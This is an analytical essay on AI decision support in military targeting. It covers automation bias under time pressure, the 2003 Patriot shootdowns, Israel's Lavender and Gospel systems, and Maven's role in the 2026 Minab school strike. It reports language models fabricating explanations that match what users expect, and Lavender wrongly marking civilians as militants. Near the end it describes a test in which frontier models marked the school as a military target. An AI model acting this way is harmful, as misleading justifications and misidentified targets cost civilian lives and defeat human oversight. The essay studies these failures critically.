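The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people with little data should often ignore some of it. He and his colleagues studied fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and considers each next clue only if the previous ones don't separate them. To guess which of two airfields is more likely to survive the next hour, a staff could first ask whether either is out of missile range, and consider air defences only if the answer is the same for both.

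In Gigerenzer's tests, take-the-best often predicted new cases at least as well as a statistical model that weighed every clue, when both were fitted to small samples. A complex model has many quantities to estimate, so with few cases it fits chance patterns in the sample. A simple rule is less prone to this because it has much less to estimate, though it may be slightly wrong everywhere.

Nemkova used data from real conflicts to test how well models predict whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days will exceed the recent level by more than 30%. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, used eleven summary figures such as recent deaths and their trend. On 660 test cases, it scored 0.402 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed escalations and false alarms. Two older language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, scored 0.374 and 0.333. They seemed to judge by the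 country alone. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, and missed all five that occurred there.

This is weaker support for simple models than it looks. The language models initially received only the country's name and the dates. When Nemkova added evidence, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168, but that evidence was three monthly counts of events. The regression had figures on deaths, the quantity it had to predict. Even so, the regression wasn't good either. It caught 78 of the 132 escalations and raised about 178 false alarms, so only three in ten of its warnings were right.

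It was not very simple either, since it had learned from 968 earlier cases. The real counterpart to a one-clue heuristic was a rule that predicted escalation whenever deaths had already risen by more than 30% from one fortnight to the next. That rule scored about 0.31, while answering "yes" every time scored 0.333.

When comparable examples are plentiful, training on them can greatly improve accuracy. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had language models sort reports of violence in Cameroon and Nigeria into six types. For Cameroon, four small general-purpose models got between 62% and 70% right, while two models with extra training on 81,104 African conflict events got 94% and 96%. The extra training also made the models less sensitive to loaded wording, which changed up to two-thirds of the general-purpose models' answers for Cameroon. But the training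 and test events came from the same database, so the test involved little distribution shift.

Simple rules are therefore most useful when cases are few and there is good reason to believe that the main clue is reliable and will stay reliable. They don't fix the other problems. A one-line rule that uses an obsolete no-strike list is as wrong as a neural network that uses it, and an enemy who discovers the rule has to fake only one feature. The models in *WARBENCH* that compared troop numbers were also following a simple rule, but they used troop numbers because no other clue was left in the text, and nobody had checked that the clue was a good one.

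## Can an operator catch a bad recommendation in the time available?

The person who has to approve a recommendation is usually the last safeguard against a wrong one. An officer with two minutes to approve a plan for the twelve fighters may send them to a cratered runway because the program listed it as open. Or he may reject a sound plan, and the pilots burn fuel while the staff makes a worse one.

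Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Sending the fighters to the cratered runway is an error of commission, while ignoring a real launcher because the detector didn't flag it is an error of omission.

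Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence shows that it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while men in the ship's combat centre reported it descending. The crew may therefore have misread the system more than they distrusted it.

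Time pressure could make either failure more likely. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) suggests that automation bias may worsen when time pressure strains the mental resources people need to check a recommendation. A recommendation can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust until they run out of time. A hurried person who sees the machine's answer first therefore ends up close to it.

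When people answer before seeing an AI's advice, time pressure may make them keep their own answer rather than adopt the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier study of this setup by Cao and colleagues, cutting the time people had to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less.

### Experiments with a clock

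Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicine for sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules, which together were enough to work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 American adults recruited online each worked for twenty minutes. Some saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien.

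| | Accuracy, no clock → clock | Seconds per alien | Followed the AI when it wasn't best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI's advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The accuracy score gives half marks for a medicine that worked but wasn't the best. Time pressure greatly lowered the scores of people who had no AI, but barely lowered the scores of those who had its advice from the start. It also made the second group much more likely to follow the AI when there was a better answer.

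The rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% is less serious than it looks. Half of the recommendations in that column were medicines that worked, and a participant could verify this quickly. Accepting one under time pressure is satisficing, and a sensible way to treat more aliens. Swaroop and colleagues count it as overreliance, along with accepting a wrong medicine, so the 59% doesn't measure how often participants accepted a wrong one.

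In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. When the AI's advice came first, they followed advice that wasn't best 51% of the time without the clock and 56% of the time with it, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason the difference was small is that people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared. Officers who are rushed through a crisis may also keep checking recommendations just as briefly after it ends.

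In the larger experiment, participants who followed the AI's poor advice most often in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. Those who followed poor advice less than average were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without AI, whether or not they were under time pressure. The others were not, so accuracy depends partly on who the operator is.

Advice seems to be harder to judge when people can't look at the evidence again. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their answer without seeing the photographs again. They knew the system was right 92.3%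 of the time.

The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65% to 79%. It helped slightly more after two-second views than after ten-second views, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants would have scored 92% if they had accepted every verdict, but they overruled enough correct ones to lose 13 percentage points.

Participants were poor at spotting the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice cut the share of correct answers by 44% after two-second views and by 31% after ten-second views. The system made only two errors at each speed, too few to show whether haste made this worse. Participants switched to the system's answer about as often when it was wrong (18% of trials) as when it was right (16%). Their own confidence made more difference: they switched in about 30% of trials when they had been guessing and 7% when they had been sure, whether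 or not the system was right. An officer who sees only a program's one-line summary of an image is in much the same position as a participant who was guessing.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the automated advice came before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only people without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

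So the effect of a deadline depends on which step it shortens. People with less time to look at the evidence form weaker opinions of their own and are more inclined to accept the machine's, while people with less time to reconsider tend to keep whichever answer they already have. This explanation fits most of these results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

Automation bias and aversion can also occur in the same person. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident, which is a problem when language models are overconfident.

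*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes the closest of these experiments to military planning. Participants matched missiles to missions, with tighter timing towards the end. They used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly.

### Would officers do better?

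Most of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. An officer given a one-hour introduction to a new tool might therefore be more likely to trust it too much than an officer given none.

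The survey didn't vary time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn justified using the public by saying there was no reason to expect the people who do this job to answer differently. That was a strong assumption. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues think may be due to military education and exposure to AI.

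It may, but the comparison leaves other explanations open. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of the invited cadets took part. The public answered before July 2023 and the cadets in May 2025, so the cadets had about two more years to see chatbots make mistakes. A cadet answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit is also in a very different situation from a captain on a night shift.

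Most evidence from serving officers is about their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a conservative view of how much oversight it needs. An officer can sincerely hold that view and still approve a plan without reading it after handling dozens of others that night.

Officers are also subject to anchoring and fatigue, so the direction of the laboratory results probably carries over to them, though the percentages don't. Officers know more about fuel, terrain and weapons than the public does, which should help them spot errors. But experience only helps if it has taught people to recognise the relevant mistakes. Hua and colleagues note that professional face matchers are often no better at the task than novices. A planner who rarely learns which of his approvals were wrong may likewise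 be no better than a novice at spotting bad recommendations.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a program produces ten options in eight seconds and 70% of its options are valid, which was the rate for one company's tool in the Air Force's second DASH trial. On average, three of the ten will be bad. If an operator needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the 16 minutes the staff in that trial needed to write three options themselves.

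The officer can satisfice too, by checking the ten options in order and stopping at the first that passes. If three of the ten are bad and the order is random, he will need 1.4 checks on average, or less than three minutes, and never more than four checks. He needs twenty minutes only if he compares every option to find the best one. The danger is that he will feel he must accept something, since a list of strike options seldom includes waiting. Wood and colleagues list action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing, among the biases that decision support may aggravate.

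The staff has no quick way to review every option a fast tool can produce. Checking 6,000 options at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. In practice, people look at the top few and rely on the program's ranking to screen out the rest.

These figures assume that reviewers never make a mistake. If they catch 80% of the bad options and pass every good one, then out of 100 options they pass 70 good ones and 6 bad ones, so about 8% of what passes is still bad. In general, if a share $q$ of the options is valid and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the rest, the bad share of what passes is

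$$\frac{(1-q)(1-c)}{q+(1-q)(1-c)}$$

The last column of the table below applies the earlier threshold for acting. It sets the gain from a right decision at 1 and generously counts every valid option as a success.

| Bad options caught | Bad share of what passes | Largest error cost at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 8% | 12 |
| 95% | 2% | 47 |

The value of a check therefore depends heavily on how well people do it, and rushing can remove most of that value. An officer who needs two minutes per check can handle 30 recommendations an hour. Suppose the program sends him 60 in an hour, of which 18 are bad, and he gives each one minute. If rushing cuts his catch rate from 80% to 40%, about eleven bad recommendations get through. If he checks 30 properly and holds back the rest, fewer than two get through. Holding back the rest also delays 21 good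 recommendations, which may be unacceptable during a missile attack but is usually tolerable when planning tomorrow's strikes.

A more accurate program improves these numbers but may make the reviewer worse at catching errors. According to a research review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is right 97% of the time and the officer, who sees a bad option only once in 33 recommendations, catches 20% of the bad ones. Then 2.4% of what he passes is bad. That is much lower than the 8% from a weaker program with an alert reviewer, but the figure would be only 3% without him, so he adds too little to count as a safeguard.

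An alert officer, by contrast, may reject mostly good options from such a program because good ones are so common. If he catches 80% of the bad options but also rejects 5% of the good ones, two-thirds of the options he rejects are good. This is acceptable if a rejection takes a minute and a wrong approval leads to deaths. It would be a poor trade-off for the ship's crew in the earlier missile example.

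If 8% of the options that pass the first officer's review are bad, a second reviewer who independently catches 80% of the bad ones cuts that share to 1.7%. But if the first officer missed a bad option because he didn't know how a weapon behaves in cloud, a colleague with the same training will probably miss it too.

### Errors that look right

An operator can easily spot a gross error, such as a plan that sends thirteen aircraft when there are only twelve, because it contradicts something on the screen. A few lines of code can also check for it. A subtle error is harder to catch because spotting it takes information that isn't on the screen. In the Air Force's second trial, for example, a tool failed to account for cloud blinding an infrared-guided weapon. To catch that mistake, an officer would have to know how the weapon finds its target, think of the weather and look up the forecast. Because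 the plan itself is complete and well formed, nothing in it would prompt him to do so.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a plan that leaves out the fuel trucks has no wrong line to correct. Klein's fire officer noticed that a burning house was too quiet because he had been in many burning houses and expected noise. Someone without that experience would not have noticed. This is a concern with the operators in the Air Force's third trial, who worked outside their specialities and wrote valid plans only about half the time. Recognising a bad plan is easier than writing a good one, but people who don't know why their own plan fails may approve a program's plan that fails for the same reason.

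Automatic checks change which errors reach the officer. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans contain gross errors and another 10 contain subtle ones, and that an officer catches 90% of the gross errors and 40% of the subtle ones. He catches 22 of the 30 bad plans, or 73%. If software removes the 20 plans with gross errors first, he catches only 4 of the remaining 10. The software is still worth having, because six bad plans get through instead of eight. But the officer's success rate has fallen to 40%, and a commander who remembers the old figure will trust the officer's approval too much.

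Language models make subtle errors harder to find because they also supply reasons. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that these models can fabricate justifications that match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An officer who reads the explanation may feel he has checked the plan, but checking it requires evidence from outside the system that produced both, such as a call to the control tower.

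### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

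The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report on the Tornado shows how little information the battery's crew had for checking the system's recommendation. They had about a minute to decide. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic challenge that identifies friends, and the battery lacked the data links that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. Its software used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, though in the inquiry's view they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

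They also believed that the missile was heading for them, which made holding fire seem very dangerous. As in the earlier airliner example, though, they needed much stronger evidence because the object might not be a missile. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting a few more seconds might therefore have corrected an error that the operators could not catch themselves.

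In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the 2003 Iraq war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would therefore raise as many false alarms as true ones. The board observed that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

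The board called for better identification equipment, a better shared picture of the airspace, and procedures that would give operators more oversight and control. The new procedures depend on the other two changes, because a crew with more authority to refuse a recommendation would have had no better grounds for refusing if it had the same information and the same minute to decide.

### Tired staffs make mistakes too

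A fair comparison is between a hurried officer with a tool and the same hurried officer without one. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, the AI's advice made up for most of the accuracy that people lost to time pressure. With advice, Hua and colleagues' participants were about equally accurate after two-second and ten-second views, although their unaided answers had been less accurate after the shorter views.

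Fatigue may not make people less careful when they use automated aids. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested people running a simulated industrial process, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aids kept performance high in both sessions, and the more automated aids were more effective. Participants showed less automation bias when sleepy than when rested, apparently because they knew they were impaired and watched the aid more closely. As a result, they did worse on a second task, which matters in a headquarters, where staff have many other tasks. They were also at greater risk of doing badly when they had to work without the aid again.

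The tool might also free time for judgement. If a staff that needs 19 minutes to write a plan can get one in a minute, it has 18 minutes left, enough for nine two-minute checks of the assumptions that matter most. This is the best argument for fast tools, as long as somebody makes sure the time is used for checking. Probasco and colleagues warn that organisations which expect speed and smaller staffs will rush decisions and press commanders to "do more with less". Staffs may then use the 18 minutes to produce more plans instead of checking the first one.

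Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Settling it would take an experiment in which serving officers do their own job under the same deadline, some with the tool and some without. Independent judges who don't know where each plan came from would grade the results. The experiment would also test the tool alone, since the laboratory studies suggest that people may worsen its results, and record what the officers did with any time they saved. If officers with the tool approved fewer bad plans than officers without it produced, the tool would be worth using despite some automation bias. If they just approved more plans, with the same share of bad ones, the tool would not have freed any time for judgement.

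Senior officers can take part in this kind of research. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports on 74 simulated air attacks run with 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force. The greater difficulty is that good tools make few errors to catch. If a program is right 97% of the time, fifty officers who each spend an hour or so reviewing 33 plans would together see about fifty bad ones. If they caught 80% of those, the margin of error would still be about 11 percentage points either way. The experimenters could plant more errors to get a more precise estimate, but the officers would soon learn to distrust the tool and would probably check it more carefully than they would in a war.

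## What happened when fast recommendations were used in war?

Militaries seldom publish what their decision support systems recommended or how many of the recommendations were wrong, so evidence from war is less complete than evidence from trials. The two cases with the most public detail are Israel's war in Gaza and the US air campaign against Iran in 2026. In both, most of the detail about the software comes from anonymous sources, and the army or company involved disputes some of it.

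### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army acknowledges the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and in 2023 described it on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is 730 times the old rate, but he didn't say how many of the targets were correct. The army's stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the human analyst's identification. Such a match could mean that the Gospel had become as good as the analysts or that the analysts were agreeing with everything it recommended.

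Lavender, the second system, marks people. The main account of it is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 as suspects. The army approved its wide use after staff checked several hundred of the people it marked by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

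At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 marked people in 206 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If that rate came from a check of 300 cases, the true number could be from about 2,600 to 5,200. These figures exclude relatives and neighbours killed when a strike hits a correctly identified militant at home.

Spending twenty seconds confirming a person's sex would remove few of Lavender's errors. Even if half the people wrongly marked were women, rejecting them would only cut the error rate from 10% to about 5%. The officers said that Lavender also wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with the same name as a militant. Many of these people would be men, so the check would not exclude them.

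One officer also told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked people with lower scores because superiors kept demanding more targets. Simon's house seller also lowers his standard, but he knows how much money he gives up by accepting a lower price. Lowering the cut-off on Lavender's scores would presumably mark more people who weren't militants as targets, and the army couldn't tell how many from the 10% error rate, which was measured on an earlier sample.

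The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from the known ones. He added that people made the final decisions. The lecture provides no evidence about how long reviews took, so the 20-second figure still depends on Abraham's sources.

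Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that large numbers of targets leave less opportunity for careful review, and that people tend to defer to AI outputs because they seem authoritative. If the officers' accounts are accurate, much of the hurry in Gaza came from the number of targets. A man who has gone home for the night may be there for hours, long enough for more than a 20-second check, but the officers had dozens of other names to review.

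### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Its staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and lets commanders manage an operation from targeting to command and control. In a video described by ABC 17 News, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies potential targets and moves them into a single workflow for leaders to consider. He said this work had previously taken eight or nine systems.

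The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises that week's newspaper reports. According to the *Washington Post*, Maven, which contained Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *The Guardian* reported that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

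Much of the information about how Centcom used Maven comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's sources included officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who asked not to be named. They said that in past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

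It isn't clear how many of the 1,000 targets came from the software. The Decoder's later article *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, but the *Post* had reported hundreds, and 1,000 was the number US forces struck. A target that Maven ranked or passed along may also have been on a list for years. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* gives the official position of Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, that the military uses advanced AI to process large amounts of data and that humans make the final targeting decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

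### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base and given separate entrances, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

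The US military's target database still listed the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

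The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, two years after the walls went up, and probably already showed that the school was separate from the base. A newer image would have shown much the same walls, and someone would still have had to ask what they were for, so the age of the imagery explains less than it seems to.

Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. It seems to have qualified as a good enough target because of the information in its record, and nobody checked whether that information was still accurate. The loss therefore came entirely from poor data rather than from stopping the search early.

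The target then passed through the kill chain, the military's term for a series of steps that traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Anyone who read "naval facility" in the file was relying on the same old entry, no matter how many people checked the target.

Several checks could have brought in other evidence. Albergotti reports that people usually look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and flag anomalies, so that image-analysis software can compare old and new satellite photographs. His sources didn't know whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the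 first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the attack, but it's unclear whether it used vetting.

In recent years, specialists in protecting civilians had also routinely reviewed targets, though no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's units for this work, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings, but it might not have caught the error.

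Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February, a Saturday, which is a working day in Iran. Counts of the dead differ:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, of whom 120 were children, based on Iranian data that nobody has independently verified.
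- Iranian state media gave 165 in the first days, and the state broadcaster later gave 168, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).
- Common Dreams puts the toll at 175 or more, in an article on the *New York Times*' March report of a US targeting mistake.

International journalists had almost no access to the area when the first counts appeared. The differences don't affect any conclusion about the software.

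### Bad data, or too much trust in software?

In March, unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. Minab was a deliberate target, meaning that planners had selected it in advance, and it was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to get public information about the school into the database. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people.

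Six months later, Bloomberg's sources blamed flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, as the earlier account had, but also the cuts in civilian protection, the rush to finalise targets and an over-reliance on AI. By over-reliance they meant that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why the personnel expected this. Their over-reliance was a form of automation bias called an error of omission, since they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

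Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's data, but that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News, "The Bloomberg reporting is wrong," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He thought human error was the likely cause and advised waiting for the final investigation.

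These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. None of them claims that Maven invented the target, and relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. Software that works as its contract requires can still make an accident more likely if its users believe it does more. The accounts still disagree about whether Centcom's staff believed that of Maven, and whether they would have checked the target more carefully without it. The public evidence on both points comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government has seen.

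After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. To catch the Minab error, they would have needed a source beyond the target database, such as the analyst's 2019 note, a recent photograph or a business directory, because the database held only one old entry and nothing that contradicted it. The Decoder mentions that targeting experts have proposed a similar check, which would automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person.

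### The hearing, and the missing report

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre, and includes Abraham's article on Lavender among the documents submitted for the record. Nobody from Centcom or Palantir was listed as a witness, so the people who could have described how staff approved the Minab target didn't testify.

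Democratic lawmakers had already asked Hegseth in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon's report could answer these questions. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a plan to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. In mid-November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released the report, and an official declined to comment, citing an ongoing investigation.

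A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could withhold the report indefinitely without breaking this requirement by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

### The same school as a test for AI models

An experiment has since partly tested Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* on 17 November 2026. One of its experiments used public satellite photographs of the Minab area from 2024 and 2025 that showed the wall between the school and the base. The researchers asked each model 32 times to mark military targets with either coordinates or boxes, sometimes limiting it to three targets. They counted a hit on the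 school if a marked point fell inside the building's outline or a box covered it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of the 32 trials (69%), more often than any other model. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that OpenAI's models never marked it in this version, though three of them did in 9, 11 and 13 trials when the researchers described the task differently. Models from Google, xAI and DeepSeek also sometimes marked civilian objects as military targets in the study.

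An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged the results were unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly against our rules". He said the company bans users who do such things and had begun work on more safeguards before Vals published. He added that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. Anthropic also said the test measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation.

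The test provides no evidence that Claude chose the school in February. Reuters reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so that model can't have chosen it. Vals didn't have the versions that AI companies adapt for government use, and its test left out the legal checks, targeting procedures and human oversight that surround a real decision.

The overall percentage may also combine different kinds of mistakes. A model that drew one large box around the base and included the school by accident would have scored a hit, just like a model that singled out the school. The first model misjudged where the base ends and the second misjudged what the building is, so a planner would fix these mistakes differently.

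With 32 trials, the true rate behind the 69% could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%, and a result of no hits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. More trials would narrow those ranges, but they would still cover only one school beside one base, so they couldn't show how often the models mistake schools for targets in general. A model that doesn't mark the school also hasn't necessarily recognised it as a school, because it may have rated three other targets higher.

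The Vals experiment weakens Albergotti's claim, at least for recognising a building from its picture. The model made the error even with current images, so adding newer photographs to a planning system wouldn't be enough if a similar model had to interpret them. But his argument also relied on AI's ability to compare old and new images and to search public records, which the experiment didn't measure. An officer who wants a second opinion on a building would therefore do better to ask for a search of local listings than to show the same picture to another model.

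### Was there time to check?

The United States had a military reason to strike at Minab on the first morning of the war, but no comparable reason to leave checking the target until then. A Revolutionary Guard headquarters may well be worth more as a target in the first hour of a war, before its staff scatter. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, which makes the strike look like a case of fatal haste, but planners could have checked the site earlier. The school was a fixed building, they had years of records on the site, and the United States chose the day the war began.

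The number of targets was a more serious obstacle to vetting. If full vetting takes two hours per target, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours, or two weeks of work for 25 analysts. That would be hard for a staff that has lost specialists, but possible for a planned campaign. The staff could also have vetted the doubtful entries first, starting with those nobody had updated for years. Dropping one unverified building from a list of 1,000 would have reduced the first day's strikes by only 0.1%.

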